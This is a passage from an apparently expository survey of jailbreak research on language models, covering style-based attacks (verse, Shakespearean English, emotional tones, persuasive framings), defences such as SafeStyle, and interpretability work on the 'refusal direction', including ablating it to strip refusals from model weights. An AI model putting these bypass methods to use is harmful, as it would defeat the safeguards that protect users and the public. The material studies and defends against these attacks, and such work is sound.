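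A smaller experiment suggests that turning a bare phrase into a request accounts for little of the effect. Xiao and colleagues took 50 harmful subjects and added six fixed styles to each. Asking for a list, which turns the phrase into a request, raised the ASR by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Asking for a reply in Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7 points, with an increase in 31 of the 36 models. News stories raised it by 13.4 points, poems by 10.2, legal documents by about 5 and code by about 4. Most of the increase seems to come from unusual literary registers, although all six styles change the form of the answer as well as the form of the question.

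The researchers also looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For the 35 models whose attention weights they could read, they subtracted the average attention on the harmful subject from the average on the style pattern. Models with a larger difference tended to show more inflation, but the correlation was moderate (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.456, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly) and did not hold on two of the seven benchmarks taken separately. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

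### Learning the weakness and unlearning it

Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence because it varies the suspected cause directly. The researchers rewrote 1,000 harmless instructions as requests for lists, as requests for poems, or with no style. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version and tested every copy on harmful requests in each style.

All of this fine-tuning raised the ASR to some extent, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does, but the rise was much larger when the training and test styles matched. A model fine-tuned on harmless poems complied more often with requests for harmful ones, and the same was true of lists. Mixing style-free instructions into the training set removed most of the effect. Fine-tuning on lists weakened refusals the most overall, including refusals of requests in other styles, and fine-tuning on instructions in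 varied styles weakened them the least.

After the training, harmful requests that asked for a list in different words also succeeded more often, whereas the success rate of requests that shared only the word "create" rose much less. So the model had associated compliance with a kind of task, not just with the words "create a list". This association may still be a template, but its cue is more abstract than the risky words and fixed phrases that Kim and Kim studied.

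Xiao and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage with a method they call SafeStyle. It adds 50 examples of refused harmful requests to the fine-tuning data, with the requests written in the same style as the other data. In the main tests, the other data consisted of 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style. The table shows how much the ASR on harmful requests in that style changed from the model's starting level, in percentage points. The last column shows the results for Qi and colleagues' method, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply.

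| Model and fine-tuning style | No defence | Safety examples in assorted styles | SafeStyle | First tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, poems | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
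| Gemma-3-12B, Shakespearean English | +16.0 | +11.2 | −10.5 | +26.7 |

Refusals in assorted styles helped, but only refusals in the matching style prevented the damage in every row. They could also reduce a weakness that existed before any fine-tuning. Qwen and Llama often complied with harmful requests for replies in Shakespearean English, and SafeStyle cut their ASR on these by 50.5 and 34.0 points.

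Protecting the first tokens worked nearly as well as SafeStyle in most cases, though it clearly failed in one case on Gemma. It usually reduced quality more than SafeStyle did, and it improved Llama's poem writing less. Because the method uses no information about style, its success suggests that fine-tuning on a style does much of its harm by changing how the model opens its reply. That would link the weakness to style with the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found.

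The same kind of repair also worked for past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests mixed with ordinary conversations, then tested it on harmful requests that were not in the training data. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the past-tense ASR fell from 74% to 24%, and false refusals on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the ASR was zero, but false refusals reached 22%, and at 30% they reached 61%. Every refusal in the training set was the same stock sentence. Kim and Kim's results suggest that this wording caused some of the false refusals, so varied or reasoned refusals might have caused fewer. Xiao and colleagues measured SafeStyle's side effects mainly as changes in helpfulness on ordinary instructions, which can miss false refusals of harmless requests that sound risky.

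Training on output text can therefore cover a style the developer anticipated, with a few dozen to a few hundred examples. It helps less with other styles. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on news stories and averaged the results over all six styles, SafeStyle lowered the ASR by 1.6 points, and safety examples in assorted styles lowered it by 1.0. After fine-tuning on legal documents, the reductions were 1.5 and 0.9 points. Most of SafeStyle's advantage depends on knowing the style in advance, and an attacker can use a different one.

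### Changing the tone

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 tones, including polite, fearful, flattering and threatening, and tested them on 16 models. They made one set of rewrites with fixed phrases and another with GPT-4.1, which fitted the tone to the content. On HarmBench requests, the GPT-4.1 rewrites raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 63.0% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 9.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini. On the largest Qwen model they tested, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 7.0%.

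The paper's success rates are much lower when broken down by tone. Averaged over all the models, the most effective tones on HarmBench were curiosity at 13.8%, fear at 13.2% and compassion at 12.2%, while threats succeeded 2.8% of the time. In the results by model, the GPT-4.1 rewrites average about 36%. The most likely explanation is that those results count a request as successful if any of the 11 tones worked, whereas the plain wording, which averaged about 10%, had one attempt. If that is right, eight of the 11 tones did worse than the plain request, five of them succeeding less than half as often, and most of the headline increase comes from having 11 attempts instead of one.

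The three tones that did better also give evidence about the user's purpose. Someone who asks fearfully or compassionately may well want to protect somebody, so these tones change more than the style of the request. Hostile tones, which leave the apparent purpose as bad as before or make it worse, did not help.

Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 rewrites each message in neutral language before the target model reads it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ASR on HarmBench fell from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the level for the plain wording. On the JailbreakHub benchmark, it fell from 73.1% to 14.6%, although the plain wording had succeeded 59.6% of the time. Removing the tone cannot by itself lower the rate so far below that of the plain wording, so GPT-4.1 is probably also softening some requests. This may be useful in a product, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the original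 problem was due to style.

### Verse

The most widely reported experiment of this kind is *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, in which Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models from nine providers harmful requests written in verse. People wrote 20 of the poems, in English and Italian, and these succeeded 62% of the time on average. The language model DeepSeek-R1 also converted 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, into English verse. These versions succeeded 43.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the same prompts in prose.

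The second figure is more useful because the automatic set is large and each poem in it has a prose original to compare it with. The hand-written poems are a small, curated set, and the paper reports no success rate for the same requests in prose. They therefore show what skilled adversarial verse can achieve, but not how much the verse raised the success rate.

| Provider | ASR in prose | ASR in automatic verse |
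|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer harmful requests in verse than in prose (0.6% against 2.3%), and GPT-5's rate rose only from 1.1% to 6.1%. For the hand-written poems, the paper's text gives rates of 45–55% for the Claude models, but its table gives 10%, 35% and 45%.

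Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models are better at refusing harmful requests written in verse, perhaps because they cannot work out what a metaphor refers to. Smaller models did refuse more often within the GPT-5 family, but not among the Qwen models, the Llama 4 models or OpenAI's open-weight models. Of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the smaller answered 23.3% of the requests written in verse and the larger 8.9%. Any trend with size is weak compared with the differences between providers.

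A panel of three models judged the replies by majority vote, and five people checked a sample of 600. The researchers describe the agreement as strong and the labelling as conservative, but their criteria count "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe even if the reply contains nothing usable. All three judge models were also among the 25 tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. These overlaps could bias the absolute rates but are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 72% and 5%.

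The bigger uncertainty is what the poems changed. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) notes that the experiment did not control for metre, rhyme, figures of speech or complexity, so the effect might come from any dense and unfamiliar writing. He also objects that the researchers withheld the poems and that nobody had replicated the result independently. Xiao and colleagues provide some independent support, since they found a large effect with Shakespearean English, another literary register. But the hand-written poems expressed the requests through metaphor and imagery, and the automatic ones imitated their style. A model that answers such a poem may have failed to recognise the harmful request, or it may have recognised the request but not learned to refuse it in verse. ASRs cannot separate these explanations, so one has to look at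 the model's activations.

The differences between providers matter most for the second premise. If supervising output text always produced refusals that verse could evade, all nine providers should have had roughly the same problem. The two with the lowest rates must have done something different in their training data, their training method or the filters around the model, but an outside tester cannot tell which.

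### The frontier models of 2026

More recently, Franco (2026) red-teamed Anthropic's models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, meaning he deliberately tried to break their safeguards. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, he ran four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which also develops the attack software. He had access only to the text the models returned. An attempt counted as successful if at least two of three judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

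| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation and fixed framings | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Persuasion in a single attempt | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| Search over many alternative rewordings | 11.51% | 6.10% |

The repeated rewriting covered only part of the requests, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, so the two figures in that row are not directly comparable. A revised version of the study required four of five judges to agree, which reduced the number of harmful answers from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. It also added Fable 5.1, which gave 1,282 harmful answers across only half as many kinds of attack. According to Franco, Fable 5.1 had lost most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8.

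The six static attacks each apply one fixed transformation to every request and don't use the model's replies. Three encode or split up the text, which disguises the request more than it changes its style, and two others add examples or give the model a role to play. The sixth presents the request as an encyclopedia article, which is close to a pure style change. The static attacks succeeded 85 times against Opus 4.8 and 21 times against Fable 5. If all of these successes came from the encyclopedia framing, it worked on at most 1.1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.3% of requests to Fable 5.

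The more successful attacks gave the model a reason to help, for example by presenting the request as security training or as information for worried parents. Franco calls the remaining weakness "contextual, not lexical". These attacks change the apparent purpose of the request, so they are not style changes by the definition above. A model that complies has relied on a false account of why the user is asking. Most successes of the two feedback-driven attacks came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting.

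These percentages need careful interpretation because the requests range in seriousness from child exploitation to medical, legal and financial advice. The category that includes such advice accounted for 105 of the 477 harmful answers that the search attack obtained from Fable 5. The tests also left out the monitoring and filters of a finished product, which would probably lower the rates.

A fixed change of form that defeated most chat models in 2024 would probably achieve little against these systems, at least if their developers had seen it before. Franco's study is weaker evidence about unfamiliar styles, because the encodings and role-play Franco tested have circulated publicly for years, and the tests didn't include verse or changes of tense. The closest available comparison for verse is Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier Anthropic model. In the experiment by Bisconti and colleagues, its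 ASR rose from 2.0% in prose to 5.5% in automatically generated verse.

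## The refusal direction inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request written as a poem may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and complied anyway. To tell which, we need to know how its activations represent refusal. The best-known account comes from Arditi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), who found a single direction that controls refusal in each chat model they tested. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

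### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the chat-template markers that follow the user's request. They computed the difference between the two averages separately for each layer $l$ and marker position $i$:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

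The difference-in-means vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to a single prompt but keeps whatever separates the two sets of prompts. That could include the harm itself, the refusal the model is about to write, and any differences in wording between the sets.

The formula gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on held-out prompts and chose one that suppressed refusal when removed, caused refusal when added, and left the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They excluded the last layers, where a vector might simply block particular words of an apology.

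To compare the candidate directions quickly, they measured refusal by the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal token such as "I". They therefore chose the direction for its control over the first word of the reply, which is also where Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model most. The main tests used whole replies, so the result does not depend on this shortcut. But this way of choosing a direction would tend to favour a signal that triggers the stock refusal over one that represents harm without immediately producing an apology.

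### Removing the direction and adding it

Let $\hat r$ be the chosen vector scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces an activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

The number $\hat r^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ lies along the direction. Multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives the part of $x$ along that direction, which the subtraction removes.

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, and that the harmful mean was $(5, 5)$ and the harmless mean $(2, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful mean lies $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ units along this direction, and ablation gives

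$$(5, 5) - 7\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The harmless mean lies 2 units along the direction, and ablation moves it to $(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, the same point as the ablated harmful mean. The later layers therefore receive the same values for both. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions remain, so the activations for a question about explosives still differ from those for one about gardening. Ablation also reduces the harmless mean's component along the direction from 2 units to 0, and changing harmless activations in this way is one way it can cause side effects.

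Activation addition, the opposite test, adds the full vector to the harmless mean. The result is $(2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5)$, the harmful mean, so the later layers receive an activation typical of harmful requests even though the request is harmless.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token so that no layer could restore it, but added it at only one layer. Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to refuse, while addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal.

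"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the effects of ablating (removing) and adding the refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some had gone through preference training and others only supervised fine-tuning. The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench. String matching detected refusal phrases in the replies, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, checked them for harmful content. Without intervention, the models refused nearly every harmful request. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply in all 13 models and the replies often contained harmful content. With the direction added, the models refused most of a set of harmless instructions.

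Removing the direction had less effect when the system prompt included instructions to avoid harmful content. On HarmBench, Llama-2-7B without the direction gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which includes such instructions. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen's default prompt has no such instructions, and its results barely changed. Presumably, a model without the direction can still follow an instruction to decline, as it would any other instruction. If so, the direction accounts for the refusals that training instils, but a model can also refuse by following instructions in its prompt.

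The side effects on general ability were small. Llama-3-70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9 before, and 90.8 against 91.2 on school mathematics problems. But all the models did somewhat worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Llama-3-70B fell from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of these questions come close to topics that models refuse.

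### Refusal, knowledge and judgement

These results show that refusal is separate from knowledge of the subject. Ablation adds no information to a model, so the model must already have had the knowledge behind anything it then writes about a dangerous topic. Safety training had left that knowledge in place and added something that usually kept the model from using it. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding, from output text, that a safety-trained model continued a harmful answer much as its base model did.

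Ablating or adding the refusal direction doesn't show whether it represents the harmfulness of a request. Ablation stops refusals, but it could do so by removing a representation of harm, a reaction to risky-sounding words, or a later signal that starts the refusal whatever caused it. Addition makes the model refuse harmless requests, which could happen either because the model now classifies them as harmful or because the addition triggers refusal while the model still classifies them as harmless.

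Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" for what the vector does and leave open what it represents, which might be harm, danger or nothing with a simple interpretation. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) provides evidence that representing harm and refusing can be separate. It found that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could represent a translated request as harmful and still comply because the activation lay too little along the refusal direction.

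The refusal direction plays at least a part in some attacks that use only text. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix for Qwen-1.8B, a string found by automated search that made the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. They acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one small model. They also describe the study as an existence proof rather than a careful account of how best to extract the direction, and warn that the findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Other kinds of training can spread refusal out rather than concentrate it so heavily.

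### More than one direction

Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more by starting from a random vector and adjusting it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

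Their vectors suppressed refusal about as well as the difference in means did and disturbed the model less.

| Model | TruthfulQA score, no intervention | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Across seven models, the optimised direction avoided on average about 40% of the drop in TruthfulQA performance caused by the difference-in-means direction, though only a tenth of it on Qwen2.5-3B. So part of that drop comes from other things that the difference in means picks up along with refusal. For many models, and Qwen 2.5 in particular, most of the candidate vectors from that method had side effects too large for them to be usable.

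The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions. They trained $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This set is a cone. With $N = 1$ it is a single direction, and with $N = 2$ it is a quarter of a plane. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, the larger models had cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions (an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536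 in the smallest).

A cone of directions that cause refusal when added is no surprise, even if the model uses only one. Take a direction $b$ at an angle $\theta$ to the true one. Adding $\alpha$ units of $b$ also adds $\alpha\cos\theta$ units of the true direction, so a larger dose makes up for a poor aim. Ablation is a stricter test. If an activation has $a$ units along the true direction, removing $b$ leaves

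$$a\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

Ablating a direction 60 degrees from the one that carries the refusal signal leaves three quarters of the signal, and ablating one at 90 degrees leaves all of it. So if ablating each of several perpendicular directions on its own stops refusals, a single direction read in a single place cannot explain the result.

The directions could still be successive stages of one process. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, ablated it, and saw the difference-in-means direction weaken in later layers. The same happened the other way round. Geometry alone therefore does not make two directions independent, because the layers between them can turn one signal into the other. The researchers replaced the right-angle condition with a stricter one, which they call representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$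 meet it if, at every layer,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v},\, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } u},\, v\big)$$

That is, removing either one leaves the other as strongly present as before. They found several directions that approximately meet this condition and still suppress refusal far more than random vectors do, though each further direction had less effect than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone.

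The independent refusal directions seem to contribute to a total that must reach a certain level before the model refuses, rather than serve as backups for one another. If each direction could produce a refusal alone, the model would still refuse after one was ablated, but ablating any one of them stops some refusals. An attacker would therefore not need to find every direction to keep the total below that level.

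Finding a vector by optimisation also doesn't prove that the model uses it. With thousands of dimensions to search, gradient descent may find a direction that disrupts refusal but plays no part in how the model handles ordinary prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues tried to rule this out by searching for text that suppresses one of the independent directions. They found suffixes that did, which shows that text can affect the direction. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. But the search also rewarded an agreeable opening to the reply, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of the 36%. The researchers also note as a limitation that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. Their search may therefore have missed mechanisms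 that work differently.

False refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request, may be spread across even more directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measured how many principal components (the axes along which activations vary most) are needed to capture 80% of the variation in each kind of refusal. False refusals needed substantially more than refusals of harmful requests. Removing one direction may therefore work poorly against false refusals. But the difference may arise only because harmless prompts cover more subjects, and variation between prompts is weaker evidence than the effect of an intervention.

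### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for instance because a question makes no sense or asks for something they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four cover incomplete questions, unanswerable questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. The last covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

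In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Several pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

When the researchers added the directions, though, the differences in behaviour nearly vanished. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. Every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Results for the other two models were mostly similar, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control knob for refusal.

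The headline figures are not very strong evidence for this, because a model that refuses almost everything looks the same whichever direction caused the refusals. The results at lower strengths are more informative. The directions for incomplete questions and the other non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually at those strengths, but refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together.

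Ablation gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after the researchers ablated one direction.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
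| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most directions computed from a single category had little effect, with a few exceptions in Qwen. One direction computed from a mixture of all the categories removed most refusals in every model. The study's title is therefore only partly right, because its most effective intervention was again a single direction.

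Simple geometry could explain why the mixture did so much better. Suppose each category's direction combines a part common to all 11 with a part of its own, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Ablating one category's direction then removes half of the common part. The separate parts largely cancel in the average of all 11 directions, so ablating that average removes about 92% of the common part. If a model refuses whenever enough of the common part is present, removing half of it may change little, while removing 92% would stop most refusals. Adding any of the directions would still work, because adding more of it makes up for its imperfect alignment with the common part. This account is too simple for the pairs that were nearly at right angles, but it reconciles most of the steering results with most of the ablation results.

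Joad and colleagues write that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals in place. In their summary of results, however, the same direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. These results are hard to reconcile because six of the 11 categories concern safety.

They also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A small set of features was active in many kinds of refusal, but many others appeared in only one or two, such as a feature for short replies saying that the model doesn't understand or one for legal disclaimers. Steering the model along ten refusal features at once made it refuse much as the original directions had, while random sets of features had a much weaker effect.

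### How a model refuses and whether it refuses

The 11 directions produced similar refusal rates, but the content of the refusals differed. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human, and those from incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion. Some of the safety directions led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers, and others to warnings about harm and illegality.

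These comparisons don't show whether a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this with questions about Gemma-2-9B's hidden instructions, which the model declines for reasons other than harm. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and ordinary prompts and added it to the activations for ten of these questions. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but terms such as "dangerous", "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the model introduced itself as an AI assistant before the intervention, and afterwards it declined to provide anything "that could be used to harm others".

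The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that part of the first result reflects a general move towards stock refusals, because the list of safety words also included "I cannot provide".

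They also used a sparse autoencoder to remove the 250 features most closely tied to one kind of prompt, either harmful requests or questions about the model, and had GPT-4o mini classify 20 replies to each kind of prompt. A deflection is a reply that changes the subject or reframes the question without openly refusing. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages. Layer 20 is near the middle of the 42-layer network, and layer 31 is about three quarters of the way through.

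| Prompts | Intervention | Formal refusals | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model | None | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| About the model | Features removed at layer 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmful | None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Features removed at layer 20 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful | Features removed at layer 31 | 15 | 3 | 2 |

For questions about the model, most of the lost refusals became deflections. For harmful requests at layer 20, five of the six lost refusals did not. At layer 31, three of the five lost refusals of harmful requests became deflections, and the model tended to move from "I cannot provide" to calling the request dangerous. The wording of a refusal can therefore change partly independently of the decision to refuse, more clearly for some requests than for others. With 20 prompts of each kind, a difference of two or three replies could easily be chance. The researchers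 tested only Gemma, though they repeated the vocabulary experiment on its 2-billion-parameter version.

Even so, the separation affects how to interpret ablation results based on detecting refusal phrases. Khindkar and Povarova also scored the replies with a phrase-based classifier. By that measure, removing the features at layer 20 cut refusals of questions about the model from 20 out of 20 to 7, but the judge model classified only two replies as neither refusing nor deflecting.

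## Training refusals that are harder to remove

Directional ablation removes refusals from many chat models because those refusals depend heavily on one or a few directions in the activations. Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, which practitioners call abliteration. Safety training may not have to concentrate refusal in this way. One possible cause is training on stock refusals, and if so, developers could make refusals harder to remove just by changing the training text.

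### From a repeated opening to a shared direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives the link from the training loss on the first token of a refusal. A model turns the last layer's activation $h$ into a score for each token $k$ by multiplying it with that token's output vector $w_k$. Leaving out a constant, the score is $w_k^\top h$, and the probability of the token is $p_k = e^{w_k^\top h} / \sum_j e^{w_j^\top h}$. If the training refusal begins with token $r$, the loss is

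$$\ell = -\log p_r = -w_r^\top h + \log \sum_j e^{w_j^\top h}$$

Differentiating with respect to the activation gives

$$\nabla_h \ell = -w_r + \sum_j p_j w_j$$

Training pushes the activation the opposite way, towards $w_r$ and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the training set begins with "I", then $w_r$ is the same for every example. Training on requests about poison, fraud and hacking then pushes the activations towards the same vector, even though the requests have little in common. The pushes are not identical, because the average output vector depends on the model's prediction for each prompt, but they are similar.

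Labunets measures how concentrated the pushes are with the stable rank. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a matrix $M$ measure how far its rows extend along successive perpendicular directions, and

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 4 if they extend equally along four perpendicular directions.

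Let $E$ be the matrix of training targets, with a row for each of the $N$ refusals and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The product $E^\top E$ is then a diagonal matrix containing the number of refusals $c_k$ that begin with each token $k$. These counts are the squared singular values of $E$, and they add up to $N$, so

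$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

If 100 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If four different tokens each begin 25 refusals, it is 100/25 = 4. If one token begins 70 refusals and three others begin 10 each, it is 100/70, or about 1.4, so a few rare alternatives make little difference. Varying the phrase doesn't change the stable rank unless the first token changes, so "I cannot" and "I apologize" count as the same opening. If these two phrases were as common in a training set as in Llama-2-7B-Chat's own replies (96.1%), the stable rank would be at most 1.04.

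The formula describes the targets, but the activations could behave differently. The gradients at the last layer also depend on the model's predictions, and they change as they pass back through earlier layers. Labunets proves that the stable rank can change only by a bounded factor per layer in an idealised network, where each layer multiplies every example's gradient by the same well-behaved matrix. Real layers transform gradients differently for each prompt, and Labunets acknowledges that the bounds may become too loose to be useful when multiplied over many layers. So we mostly need experiments to find out whether varied openings spread out the activations.

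### Tests on a small model

Labunets ran the experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a version from each stage of training. The base version hardly refused anything, and removing the difference in means had almost no effect on it. A direction that controlled refusal was present after supervised fine-tuning, and removing it had a larger effect after the later stages. The stages differ in too many ways to attribute these changes to any one method, but the direction appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which supervises only output text.

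To test whether training on the first token moves activations along this direction, Labunets took one small training step on each of 60 prompts, recorded how the activations moved, and undid the step. On average, the activations moved towards refusal when the target was a refusal, and away from it when the target was a harmful answer or random English words. The movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 out of a possible 60, as did the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones.

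In the middle layer where ablation worked well, the main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56. Apart from the average direction, the overlap in that layer depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

Labunets then assigned refusals with 1 to 16 different first tokens to the same 80 harmful prompts. Using more first tokens raised the stable rank of the gradients at the last layer, and the stable rank was 1.9 to 2.5 times higher in the middle layer than at the last. Varying the first token therefore also affects the part of the network where the refusal direction has the most influence.

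In the most direct test, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. The models were compared at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations were more spread out and ablation removed fewer refusals. Across all of training, the most that ablation lowered the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. On 40 questions, that would be 22 lost refusals compared with 15, a difference that another training run could easily change.

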